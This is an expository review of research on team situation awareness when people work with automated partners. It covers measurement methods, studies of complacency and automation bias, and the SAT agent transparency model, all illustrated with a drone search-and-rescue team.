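# Team Situation Awareness with Automated Partners: Explanation, Shared Goals and Complacency

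## What does situation awareness mean for a team that includes a machine?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them during a task, what it means for the work, and what is likely to happen next. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, took the term from military aviation in the 1980s and have since applied it to air traffic control, surgery, driving and command posts. Team situation awareness extends the idea to people who divide a task among themselves, and increasingly with a machine. People who work with reliable automation tend to check it less and lose track of what it is doing and what is happening around them. Experiments have tested whether explanations from the machine, or goals shared with it, can prevent this. Interpreting those experiments requires knowing what a team should be aware of and how to measure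 that awareness, and researchers disagree about both.

For example, a team of three might use four drones to search a flooded valley for a missing survey party. The operator runs the mission, deciding which sectors to search first and approving or rejecting routes. The sensor operator aims the cameras and reads the images. The third member is a route-planning agent, a program that proposes a path for each drone and flies the drone along it once the operator approves.

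### Three levels, and two ways to score a team

Most of the field uses Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of research needs for military teams, adopts it unchanged. The definition has three levels. At level 1, perception, the operator sees that drone 3 has 34 per cent of its battery left and that the wind has risen. At level 2, comprehension, she realises that drone 3 cannot finish its sector and get home. At level 3, projection, she expects it to turn back in about ten minutes and leave the north bank unsearched unless another drone takes over.

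People do not move through the levels in a fixed order. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that the higher levels also steer the lower ones. For example, an operator who expects a drone to run short of power looks at its battery gauge more often. People can also keep one level while losing another. An operator who leaves the routes to the agent may still see every battery figure but stop working out what the figures imply.

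For a team, Endsley asks whether each member has the situation awareness that the member's own responsibilities require. If the sensor operator knows something that only the operator can act on, and the operator does not, the team has a gap, however well informed it is in total. Shared situation awareness is narrower. In a definition that goes back to Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, it is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things that several of them need to know. The drone team's needs might look like this:

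| Fact | Operator | Sensor operator | Route-planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sector comes first | needs it | needs it | needs it |
| Where each drone goes next | needs it | needs it | needs it |
| Where the airspace is closed | needs it | | needs it |
| Battery left on each drone | needs it | | needs it |
| When the rescue helicopter must have a decision | needs it | | |
| Focus and zoom of each camera | | needs it | |
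| Wind at flying height | | | needs it |

The table contains thirteen needs, and two or more members need each of the first four facts. Real roles involve many more private facts, so this example adds ten to each member's list, for forty-three needs in all. If one member is out of date on each of the four common facts, the team still meets 39 of its 43 needs, or 91 per cent. For example, the operator has not heard that the airspace closure has grown, and the sensor operator thinks drone 2 is heading east. The team's shared situation awareness is nevertheless zero, because at least one member who needs each common fact has it wrong. If instead all three are right about the four common facts and wrong about everything specific to their own jobs, shared awareness is perfect but team awareness falls to 10 of 43, or 23 per cent. The two scores have to match only when team awareness is perfect,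 since members who all know everything their jobs require must also agree on what they have in common.

Agreement alone is not enough, either. If all three work from yesterday's airspace map, they agree completely but may still send a drone into the helicopter's path. Shared awareness therefore has to be scored with care. In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (2009), Saner and colleagues developed a scoring procedure for pairs of people in a military rescue exercise and suggested that many existing methods may inflate scores.

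The definition also doesn't require sharing all information with everyone. The sensor operator, for example, doesn't need a wind reading on display all the time. The National Academies committee wants displays that fit each role, with filters that let one member call up another's view when it matters.

### Awareness in the system, or in the interaction

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their co-workers start from the whole system instead of the individual. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart et al., 2006) first set out their theory, using a fire crew as its example. A handheld gas analyser senses toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter carrying it reads the display and decides to get out. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk, and switches to a defensive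 response. The crew does the right thing even though no one in the chain knows the whole situation or has explained anything to anyone else.

From cases like this Stanton and colleagues draw six tenets:

- Human and non-human agents both hold situation awareness.
- Different agents have different views of the same scene.
- Whether those views overlap depends on the agents' goals.
- Communication can be non-verbal, like the pause in the doorway.
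- Awareness holds a loosely coupled system together.
- One agent can make up for another's lapse.

Stanton and colleagues define distributed situation awareness as the knowledge that is active in a system for a specific task. In their view, the members' portions of that knowledge need to be *compatible*, and looking for *shared* awareness can direct attention to the wrong parts of a task. In the drone team, the agent's wind reading may reach the operator only as an unusually short route for drone 3. On this account, that can be enough if she can interpret the route.

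A later paper from the same school, *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, says that psychologists place awareness in people's heads, engineers in displays and objects, and systems ergonomists in the interaction between the two. The choice matters after an accident. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to safety researcher Sidney Dekker's critique of the concept, argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. The meta-review *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws on 14 systematic reviews and at least 477 primary studies, similarly warns that investigators who treat awareness as a personal ability can end up accusing practitioners of having "lost" it.

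Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University and her colleagues go further and treat awareness as something a team does, rather than something anyone holds. In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), they argue that team cognition is an activity rather than a property or a product, that researchers should measure and study it at the level of the team, and that it is inseparable from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, a shorter statement of the theory, contrasts this with the older practice of studying individual knowledge and how it is spread across members. Jamie Gorman, Cooke and a co-author had already defined team situation awareness in 2006 as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions". On that view, asking whether the drone team was aware of the airspace closure means asking what its members did and said when the closure changed.

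Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, replied that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings of it, and compared the distributed account and other newer models with the existing models of individual and team awareness. Her definitions support her on sharing, because shared awareness covers only the facts that several members need. The theory never required three people with three jobs to have the same picture. The two sides do disagree about artefacts. The National Academies committee, following Endsley, lists a shared display among the *devices* through which a team builds awareness, whereas Stanton and colleagues hold that the gas analyser has some awareness of its own. This disagreement is partly about the word "awareness", but how researchers use the word determines what they measure.

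Suppose the closed airspace grows at 14:10. A researcher who follows Endsley stops the exercise at 14:12 and asks each member where the boundary now runs. One who follows Stanton reconstructs which agents had the new boundary, when they had it, and how it passed between them. One who follows Cooke checks whether the drones went round the new boundary and examines the messages that led them to do so. Stanton and colleagues applied their approach in a simulated operations room for a Royal Navy Type 23 frigate. An observer sat behind a crew member and plugged into the console to hear the radio traffic. The researchers then interviewed an expert about the decisions, extracted "knowledge objects" from the answers, and linked these into a network that shows which ones are active in each phase of the mission.

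The distributed account has the weakest measurement tools so far. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few instruments for the awareness of a system, and the primary studies that addressed it mostly modelled it without measuring it directly. A knowledge network describes how a crew worked, but an experiment on explanations needs a number that shows whether one display works better than another, and that is much harder to get from a network. Complacency is also something a person does, so most of the experiments measure individuals, whatever the researchers think about systems.

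### In what sense the agent is aware

Stanton and colleagues use a standard for situation awareness that even a kitchen thermometer meets. They write that technological artefacts have it "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information".

The National Academies committee goes further and expects both people and AI systems to keep three up-to-date models. The first covers the task environment, meaning current goals, who is doing what, and how far along each job is. The second covers teammates, so that the route-planning agent might register that the sensor operator already has three video feeds to watch. The third is a model of oneself. If the agent's wind reading is twenty minutes old, it should lower its confidence in its arrival times or alert the operator to step in. The committee calls this "AI self-awareness" and adds in a footnote that the term means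 only the ability to track one's own performance and implies no consciousness. In 2022, the committee listed whether such tracking improves coordination as an open question.

Several groups have since proposed fuller models. Gao and colleagues give the human and the AI the same internal structure, a *perceptual cycle* in which a mental model directs action, action samples and changes the world, and the results revise the model. A third such cycle describes the team and includes a "transactive" part through which members exchange what they have learned. Gao and colleagues criticize the National Academies' requirements for covering only the human side. That seems unfair, since the committee devotes separate research objectives to the AI's awareness of its teammates, of itself and of its task. Their framework does add symmetry, because it treats the AI's misreading of the human as the same kind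 of failure as the human's misreading of the AI.

The newest of these models, from *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), adds two ideas from research on human teams to Endsley's account. *Role specification* means that every member, including the AI, has a well-defined job. *Role fluidity* means that members can take over parts of one another's jobs as conditions change. These additions matter because team situation awareness depends on each member's responsibilities. If the agent starts choosing which sectors to search as well as how to fly there, the table above is out of date. The agent now needs facts that only the operator needed before, and the operator also needs to know that the handover took place. Lou and colleagues therefore treat shared awareness as something that members must keep renewing through feedback. However, their paper is a review with a research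 agenda and reports no experiment testing the extended model.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, conclude that autonomous systems cannot generate shared situation awareness with people, for three reasons. These systems lack requisite variety, which in cybernetics means having at least as many responses as the environment has kinds of disturbance. They cannot reason counterfactually, about what would have happened otherwise. They also have no "algedonic" loop, a channel like pain or pleasure that signals when something matters. The argument is conceptual, and its flat denial of counterfactual reasoning is hard to maintain now that AI agents that run on language models routinely answer what-if questions. The point about the algedonic loop is harder to dismiss. It is close to an explicit assumption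 in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, by Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), that AI agents are designed systems without higher-order goals of their own but may serve goals of their designers, such as profit, that the rest of the team does not have.

A less demanding definition of awareness is enough for most experiments. Under this definition, the route-planning agent is aware of the airspace closure if it stores the current boundary and its routes change when the boundary does. In a conventional planner, an engineer can check both by reading a variable and rerunning the plan with a different boundary. With an agent built on a language model, the second check still works, but the first is harder. The engineer can ask the agent where the boundary runs, but its answer may not match what it used to plan the route.

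### How researchers measure it

*Measuring Situation Awareness* counts 38 tools. Four procedures cover most of what matters for teams with machines.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the most thoroughly validated measure. The researcher analyses what each role needs to know and writes questions at all three levels. The questions must be relevant and clear, with answers that are objectively right or wrong. During a simulated mission, the researcher freezes the action at an unpredictable moment and hides the displays. The operator then answers from memory questions such as "How much battery does drone 3 have?", "Can it finish its sector?" and "Which drone will turn back first?" The researcher compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, scores them by level or by question, and resumes the mission. To score shared awareness, the researcher asks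 several team members the questions their roles have in common and compares their answers.

The freeze is the obvious weakness, because nobody can stop a real rescue to ask questions. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a compromise from a military training exercise, in which a questionnaire popped up on each staff member's screen twice a day. However, the times were fixed in advance, which protects less well than random timing against people preparing for the questions.

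Real-time probes question operators without stopping the mission. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the displays stay visible. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took. The reasoning is that an operator with good awareness either knows the answer or knows where to look. But operators who can postpone a question tend to answer it in a quiet moment, so the method samples the easy parts of the mission, and its scores correlate with workload.

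Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the two methods across 243 studies. SAGAT detected a difference that theory predicted in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as designed, while SPAM did so in 64 per cent of studies. Perhaps unexpectedly, SPAM was also more disruptive. Of 15 studies, 6 found that it harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 found such harm from SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness* acknowledges that the case for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by SAGAT's inventor. A critic has also objected that filtering results by statistical significance can overstate how well the measure predicts performance.

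**Ask people to rate themselves.** After the mission, the operator fills in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a set of rating scales. They cover the demands of the situation on her attention, the attention she had to give, and how well she understood what was going on. The usual formula is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Self-rating is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task, but people cannot report what they failed to notice, which is a serious flaw when studying complacency. An operator who approved every route without looking, when every route happened to be good, will probably rate her awareness highly. In most of the studies that *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers, SART scores did not correlate significantly with answers to probe questions. They did correlate with confidence and with ratings of workload, and success or failure in the task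 can affect them. It therefore matters a great deal whether a finding that explanations improved situation awareness comes from probe questions or self-ratings.

Coordinated Awareness of Situations by Teams (CAST), a method from Gorman and Cooke's group that fits the interactive theory, tests how a team responds to a disruption. The researcher plans a "roadblock", a novel event that no member can deal with alone. In the drone team, the link between the agent and drone 2 might fail while only the sensor operator can see, from the video, where the drone is drifting. The researcher records who noticed the problem first-hand, who told whom, what they did together, and whether they overcame it, and then judges how effective and efficient the interaction was.

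CAST suits mixed teams because it doesn't require questioning the machine. Lematta (2019) used roadblocks with a human navigator, a human photographer and a synthetic pilot (a program in the pilot's role), and injected failures of the automation and of the pilot itself over ten missions. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) pairs CAST with a count of how often members *push* information before anyone asks for it and how often they have to *pull* it from one another. Pushing is a sign of anticipation, since the sender must have some idea of what the receiver will need. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues used a more abstract measure, the entropy of the whole system. Higher entropy means that the team is reorganising itself, and lower entropy means that it has settled. Such team-level measures cannot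 easily show which member was unaware of the situation. A team can also get past a roadblock because one alert person compensated for two others.

Salmon and colleagues, in *Situation awareness measurement*, reviewed seventeen measures for use in command and control, judged them inadequate, and recommended combining several. That is still sensible advice, not least because the measures sometimes give conflicting results in the same experiment.

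Even a good situation awareness score does not guarantee good performance. The National Academies committee cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count leaves out the size of the effect and the studies that found none. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) collected 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation in performance, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association. The correlation may be weak partly because the relation is curved, and a straight-line correlation can understate a curve. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) found such a curve. Still, an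 explanation that raises awareness scores may not improve decisions, so an experiment has to measure decisions separately.

### When the agent is usually right

After the agent has proposed two hundred good routes in a row, the operator may show *complacency*, which means checking automation less than the risk of its errors warrants. Infrequent checking may be reasonable when errors are rare and do little harm, and an operator who inspected every waypoint would have no time for the search. *Automation bias* means following automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The operator shows it if she approves a route through closed airspace while the notice of the closure is on her other screen. In experiments with advice of this kind, the usual sign of complacency is *incorrect acceptance*, which means approving a wrong recommendation. Its counterpart, *correct rejection*,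 means turning one down.

An operator is *out of the loop* when she has lost awareness or skill because the automation does the work, and is slow to take over when it fails. Even a diligent operator can end up in this state if she learns nothing about planning routes from approving them.

*Transparency* is information shown during the task about what the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. An *explanation* is a stated reason for one particular recommendation or action, given before, during or after it. Both give the operator more to read, which can add to *workload*, the mental demand of the task. Participants usually rate their workload on a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. A line of text beside each route may tell the operator why drone 3 is turning back early, but reading it may take her eyes off drone 2.

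## Why do people lose track of what reliable automation is doing?

Pilots who fail to notice what their automation is doing are often busy with something else. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes Debra Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers report their own mistakes. Failure to monitor was the main situation awareness error, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. Gawron's example of distraction is the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami. The crew were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on, and none of them noticed in time that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude.

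An incident report can't show whether the same crew would have caught the problem without an autopilot, so researchers need an experiment in which they control when the automation fails.

### Failures that busy people miss

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two such experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives the full procedure for an experiment of the same design with 24 adults.

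Each participant had three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They were also responsible for four temperature and pressure meters, which a computer monitored for them. When a pointer moved off centre, the computer normally lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

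Every ten-minute block contained sixteen faults. For a quarter of the participants, the computer caught fourteen in each block (87.5 per cent), and for another quarter it caught nine (56.25 per cent). For the remaining half, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and in the last two blocks the computer caught none of the faults.

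In the first block, people with constant and alternating automation were about equally good at catching what the computer missed. In every later block, people with alternating automation did better. They caught more than 80 per cent after the fourth block, while those with constant automation caught about a third. When the computer stopped working completely, the constant groups improved but didn't catch up.

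People whose computer missed seven faults in a block did not perform significantly differently from people whose computer missed two, which surprised the researchers. The computers in the alternating groups missed four and a half faults per block on average, so more frequent failures alone can't explain why those groups did better. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the advantage of alternation from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, which holds that people form an opinion of a device when they first meet it and stop revising that opinion if the device always behaves the same way.

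In their second 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants only the meters to watch. The participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This counts against boredom as the explanation, since watching four meters for half an hour is duller than watching them while flying.

A monitor that misses one fault in eight is much less reliable than most cockpit equipment, so the experiments provide little evidence about failures that happen once a year. Before the main sessions, the experimenters also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though they warned them that the computer was imperfect and that they must supervise it. Some of the apparent complacency may have been participants following the instruction to focus elsewhere.

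### Taking over after a failure

An operator who does notice a failure still has to do the work herself. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car trip with an expert system, a program that derives recommendations from stored rules. The researchers compared five levels of control:

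1. The person decided alone.
2. The system advised and the person decided.
3. The system acted if the person agreed.
4. The system acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The system acted alone.

Then the expert system failed, and participants had to make decisions without it. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide, and how much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had given up. According to Endsley's later summary, they had kept level 1 awareness of the data on the screen but lost some of their level 2 understanding of what the data meant for their trip. Their workload ratings did not differ between levels of control.

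Endsley and Kiris think the change from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Someone choosing a route has to compare it with the alternatives and so learns why they are worse, but someone approving a route can examine it carefully without making that comparison. Telling people to pay attention is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, add that automation can hide a developing fault. In their example, an engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer correct for it. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In a case like this, the operator takes over when the problem is at its worst,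 without having seen it develop.

The same researchers tried to find out which parts of a task matter most for staying in the loop. They divided control into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it) and defined ten levels of automation by how the person and the computer shared these functions. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. In some trials the computer handed control back to the students without warning three times, for a minute each time. In others the researchers measured the students' awareness with SAGAT.

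While the automation was working, the students handled the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They handled fewer when student and computer both generated plans. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a fuller account of the work, reports that students who had left implementation to the computer recovered less well when it failed. However, students' awareness was higher when the computer selected the options, the opposite of what the 1995 experiment would suggest. The boxes moved fast, and students who no longer had to choose between them may have had more time to look at the screen. Results like these made it attractive to have people keep doing part of the work, though they hardly settle which part.

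The length of time away from the controls probably matters too. The first experiment in the 1992 Navy report used the same three flight tasks and alternated ten minutes of manual control with ten minutes in which the computer did one of the tasks. Participants supervised the computer only loosely, and afterwards reported half of the deliberate irregularities in its tracking and a quarter of those in its fuel management. But they showed no significant loss of performance when they took the task back. Ten minutes may be too short for people to lose skill or lose track of events.

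### Does more automation make failures worse?

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the general rule that a higher *degree of automation* improves performance while the automation works and harms it more when the automation fails. They named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

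Their main evidence is a meta-analysis from 2014 of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
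| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the benefit in normal operation is much better established than the drawbacks. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two. The workload experiments were similarly divided. The method also records only whether the original researchers found a significant difference between conditions, so it can't show how large the differences were.

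The rule seemed to apply most strongly where the machine went from interpreting information to choosing an action. In the drone team, this would be the difference between a program that marks closed airspace on the map and one that proposes a route around it. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but this is weak evidence because only two of the six measured performance after a failure. The idea does fit well with what Endsley and Kiris say about passive processing.

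Most of the 18 experiments used students, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the rule with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance when automation failed did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test. The automation, which guided crews through written procedures, never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and better guidance might well help a crew deal with that. The awareness questions were about how important various plant readings were, and an experienced operator could answer them without knowing the current readings. The study also had only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition and did not measure routine performance. When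 the operators rated their own difficulties with being out of the loop, their ratings did follow the rule.

The objection about the valve seems decisive about the failure result. But it doesn't show that the rule holds for licensed crews, and Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the rule applies to real workplaces is an open question.

### Attention goes where the work is

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a common explanation for complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They start from the fact that people must divide limited attention among several tasks. In the 1993 experiment, the target drifted off as soon as a participant stopped steering, but participants usually didn't have to act on the meters because the computer corrected most faults. Participants who shifted their attention from the meters to the joystick immediately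 steered better, usually with no bad consequences.

This process can reinforce itself. Each stretch without trouble makes the automation seem more dependable, so the operator gives it a little less attention and becomes less likely to see the errors that would change her mind. Noticing an error has the opposite effect, at least for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey's model also includes the operator's disposition, the demands of her other tasks, and the automation's reliability and consistency. Automation bias fits the same pattern. An operator who approves a route without opening the airspace notice saves the attention needed to read it.

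The model explains why competing tasks matter so much. If the meters are the only job, attention has nowhere better to go.

Moving the automated meters to the centre of the screen doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1997, twelve people did the same flight tasks with the meters there, and those whose automation had constant reliability still monitored the meters poorly. People can evidently look at a display without taking in what it shows, so a researcher who only tracks their eyes would overestimate how much they check.

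Practice alone doesn't cure complacency either. Under the model, this may be because most practice is with automation that works, so each hour adds evidence that checking is a waste of time. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

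Practice with *failures* is more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Those who saw the aid make occasional mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who did not.

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others, but a questionnaire used to identify them may largely pick out people who are inattentive in general. Gawron reports that Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students this questionnaire, which asks about attitudes to automation, and divided them at the median. The half with more "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring an automated system, but they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand. Questionnaire scores also correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs.

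### When is it right not to check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures. When an operator has several things to watch, some failures will happen while she is looking elsewhere, even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to show that she checked less often than an optimal operator would have, not just that she missed a failure.

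A simple rule makes the objection concrete. Checking is worth it when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of the check.

Suppose that the operator of the drone team needs 30 seconds to check a route, and that a careful check catches 80 per cent of errors. The agent gets one ordinary route in 200 wrong, and a bad route usually wastes 40 minutes (2,400 seconds) of searching. If the route is close to the rescue helicopter, an error could cost a drone, which the operator counts as ten hours of lost searching. After a change in the airspace closure, the agent's error rate rises to one in 20. With everything in seconds, the rule gives:

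| Route | p | d | L | p × d × L | Worth 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 0.8 | 2,400 | 9.6 | no |
| Near the helicopter | 0.005 | 0.8 | 36,000 | 144 | yes |
| After the closure changes | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2,400 | 96 | yes |
| After the change, with a distracted check | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2,400 | 24 | no |

Checking 200 ordinary routes would take the operator 100 minutes and save an expected 32, so she does better to approve them all and accept that about one will be bad. An experimenter who scores only incorrect acceptances will record her as complacent when she approves the bad route, although she did what she should have done. She would be complacent if she kept approving every route unchecked after the closure changed. The last line of the table shows that if she is too distracted to check properly, a check that still takes 30 seconds isn't worth making, and she should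 free up some attention first.

Real operators don't know p. With these figures, the break-even point for an ordinary route is one error in 64. After 200 good routes in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 67 (the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit), so the run is only just long enough to justify her trust. The run also counts as evidence only if she would have noticed a bad route. Checking also keeps her familiar with the routes in case she has to take over, a benefit the rule leaves out.

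The participants in the 1993 experiment may have been reasonable to ignore many of the faults. The faults corrected themselves after ten seconds, so missing one did little harm, and checking the meters took attention away from the other tasks that the experimenters had told people to concentrate on. But the automation missed faults three and a half times as often in one constant-reliability group as in the other. People in that group should, if anything, have checked more, yet their detection rate was no higher. The groups whose automation alternated between the same two failure rates detected far more. Moray and Inagaki could still answer that when reliability keeps changing, each look at the meters is more useful because it helps to show the current failure rate, and the experiment can't rule that out.

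The better response is to measure checking directly. Bahner and colleagues identified the plant readings needed to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones participants opened. Participants generally opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis were among those who had checked least. This is much better evidence of complacency than a missed signal, but it still isn't quite what Moray and Inagaki asked for, because verifying every diagnosis completely may not be optimal either.

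### Is complacency an explanation at all?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency and situation awareness are labels rather than explanations. They objected that people define such concepts with other broad terms instead of breaking them into measurable parts, that the concepts can't be proven false, and that people apply them to situations they weren't designed to cover.

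The first complaint fairly applies to the definition of complacency that NASA's incident-reporting system uses. Gawron quotes it as "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance". This replaces one state of mind with another and doesn't tell an investigator how to detect either. The second complaint applies to a common circular argument, which explains a pilot's missed warning by his complacency and then cites the missed warning as proof that he was complacent.

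In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens defended the three concepts in the title. They cited many experiments in which researchers measured these concepts separately from performance. For example, an operator can score low on SAGAT, a test of situation awareness, even when her decisions turn out well. Predictions about the concepts can fail, and some have. The concepts also help with diagnosis, because an operator who is overloaded needs different help from one who trusts a machine too much.

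The reply works well for situation awareness. The lumberjack rule's failed predictions, whatever their cause, are a sign that claims about awareness can be wrong. The reply works less well for complacency, which is not one of the three concepts in its title. Whether complacency is more than a label depends on how a researcher uses it. "She approved the route through closed airspace because she was complacent" explains nothing. "She opened the airspace notice for two of the twenty routes after the closure changed, when every one was worth checking" is a claim about behaviour that could be proved false from a log file, and it leaves room to ask why she checked so few. Dekker and Hollnagel were right about the first kind of statement, which is still easy to find in accident reports.

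### When a robot shares the job

People who work in a team may also check less because someone else is responsible too. Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for making less effort on a task in a group than one would alone. A second person doesn't necessarily protect against automation bias. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in 2001, crews of two still showed the bias, as pilots flying alone had.

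In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch tested whether people loaf when their partner is a machine. They asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. The images were blurred except where the participant moved the mouse, so the researchers could record which areas each person inspected and for how long. Half the participants worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had already inspected, with the defects it found marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects.

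People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people who worked with the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time, and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues conclude that those working with the robot were probably still motivated to search but paid less attention to what they uncovered. If so, they resemble the participants in the 1997 study who missed faults on meters in the middle of the screen. A team leader watching them would not have noticed a problem, and they would not have reported one.

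It is less clear that teamwork was the cause. The participants with a robot also saw its marks on the boards, and a searcher who has just seen one defect pointed out may look less hard for another. Ordinary complacency about a reliable detector would produce the same result. Cymek and colleagues did not include a group that got identical marks from software nobody described as a partner, or one that got them from a human colleague. An experiment would need the first group, and preferably the second, to separate these explanations.

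## What should a machine partner tell its team, and when?

Operators check reliable automation less because checking takes attention that their other work needs. A machine partner could make checking take less attention by showing the information behind its recommendations. If a route planner shows which airspace map it used beside each route, the operator can reject a route based on an old map without replanning it herself. Showing the map also makes her check more likely to catch an error. But most of the time she won't need this information, so designers have to choose what the machine shows and whether it does so automatically or only when asked.

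### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a common guide to what a machine should show its team. Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014. They started from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and worked out what a machine would have to show for a person to reach each one. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model.

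At level 1 the machine shows its current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. Suppose that at 14:15 the route-planning agent recommends bringing drone 3 home early. The operator's screen could show:

| SAT level | Text beside the recommendation |
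|---|---|
| 1: state, goal and plan | Drone 3 leaves its sector at 14:25 and flies home. Drone 1 takes over the north bank. Goal: both banks searched by 15:00. |
| 2: reasoning | Drone 3 has 34 per cent of its battery left. Ten more minutes of searching will use 7 per cent and the flight home 17, and the plan keeps 10 in reserve. The route avoids airspace closed as of 13:30. |
| 3: projected outcome | Drone 3 lands at 14:37. Drone 1 finishes the north bank at 14:50. If drone 3 stayed to finish its sector, it would run out of power on the way home. |
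| 3: uncertainty | The wind reading is 20 minutes old. Chance that drone 3 lands with at least 5 per cent left: 85 per cent. |

Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the SAT levels are independent kinds of information, so a designer can show a forecast without giving the reason for it.

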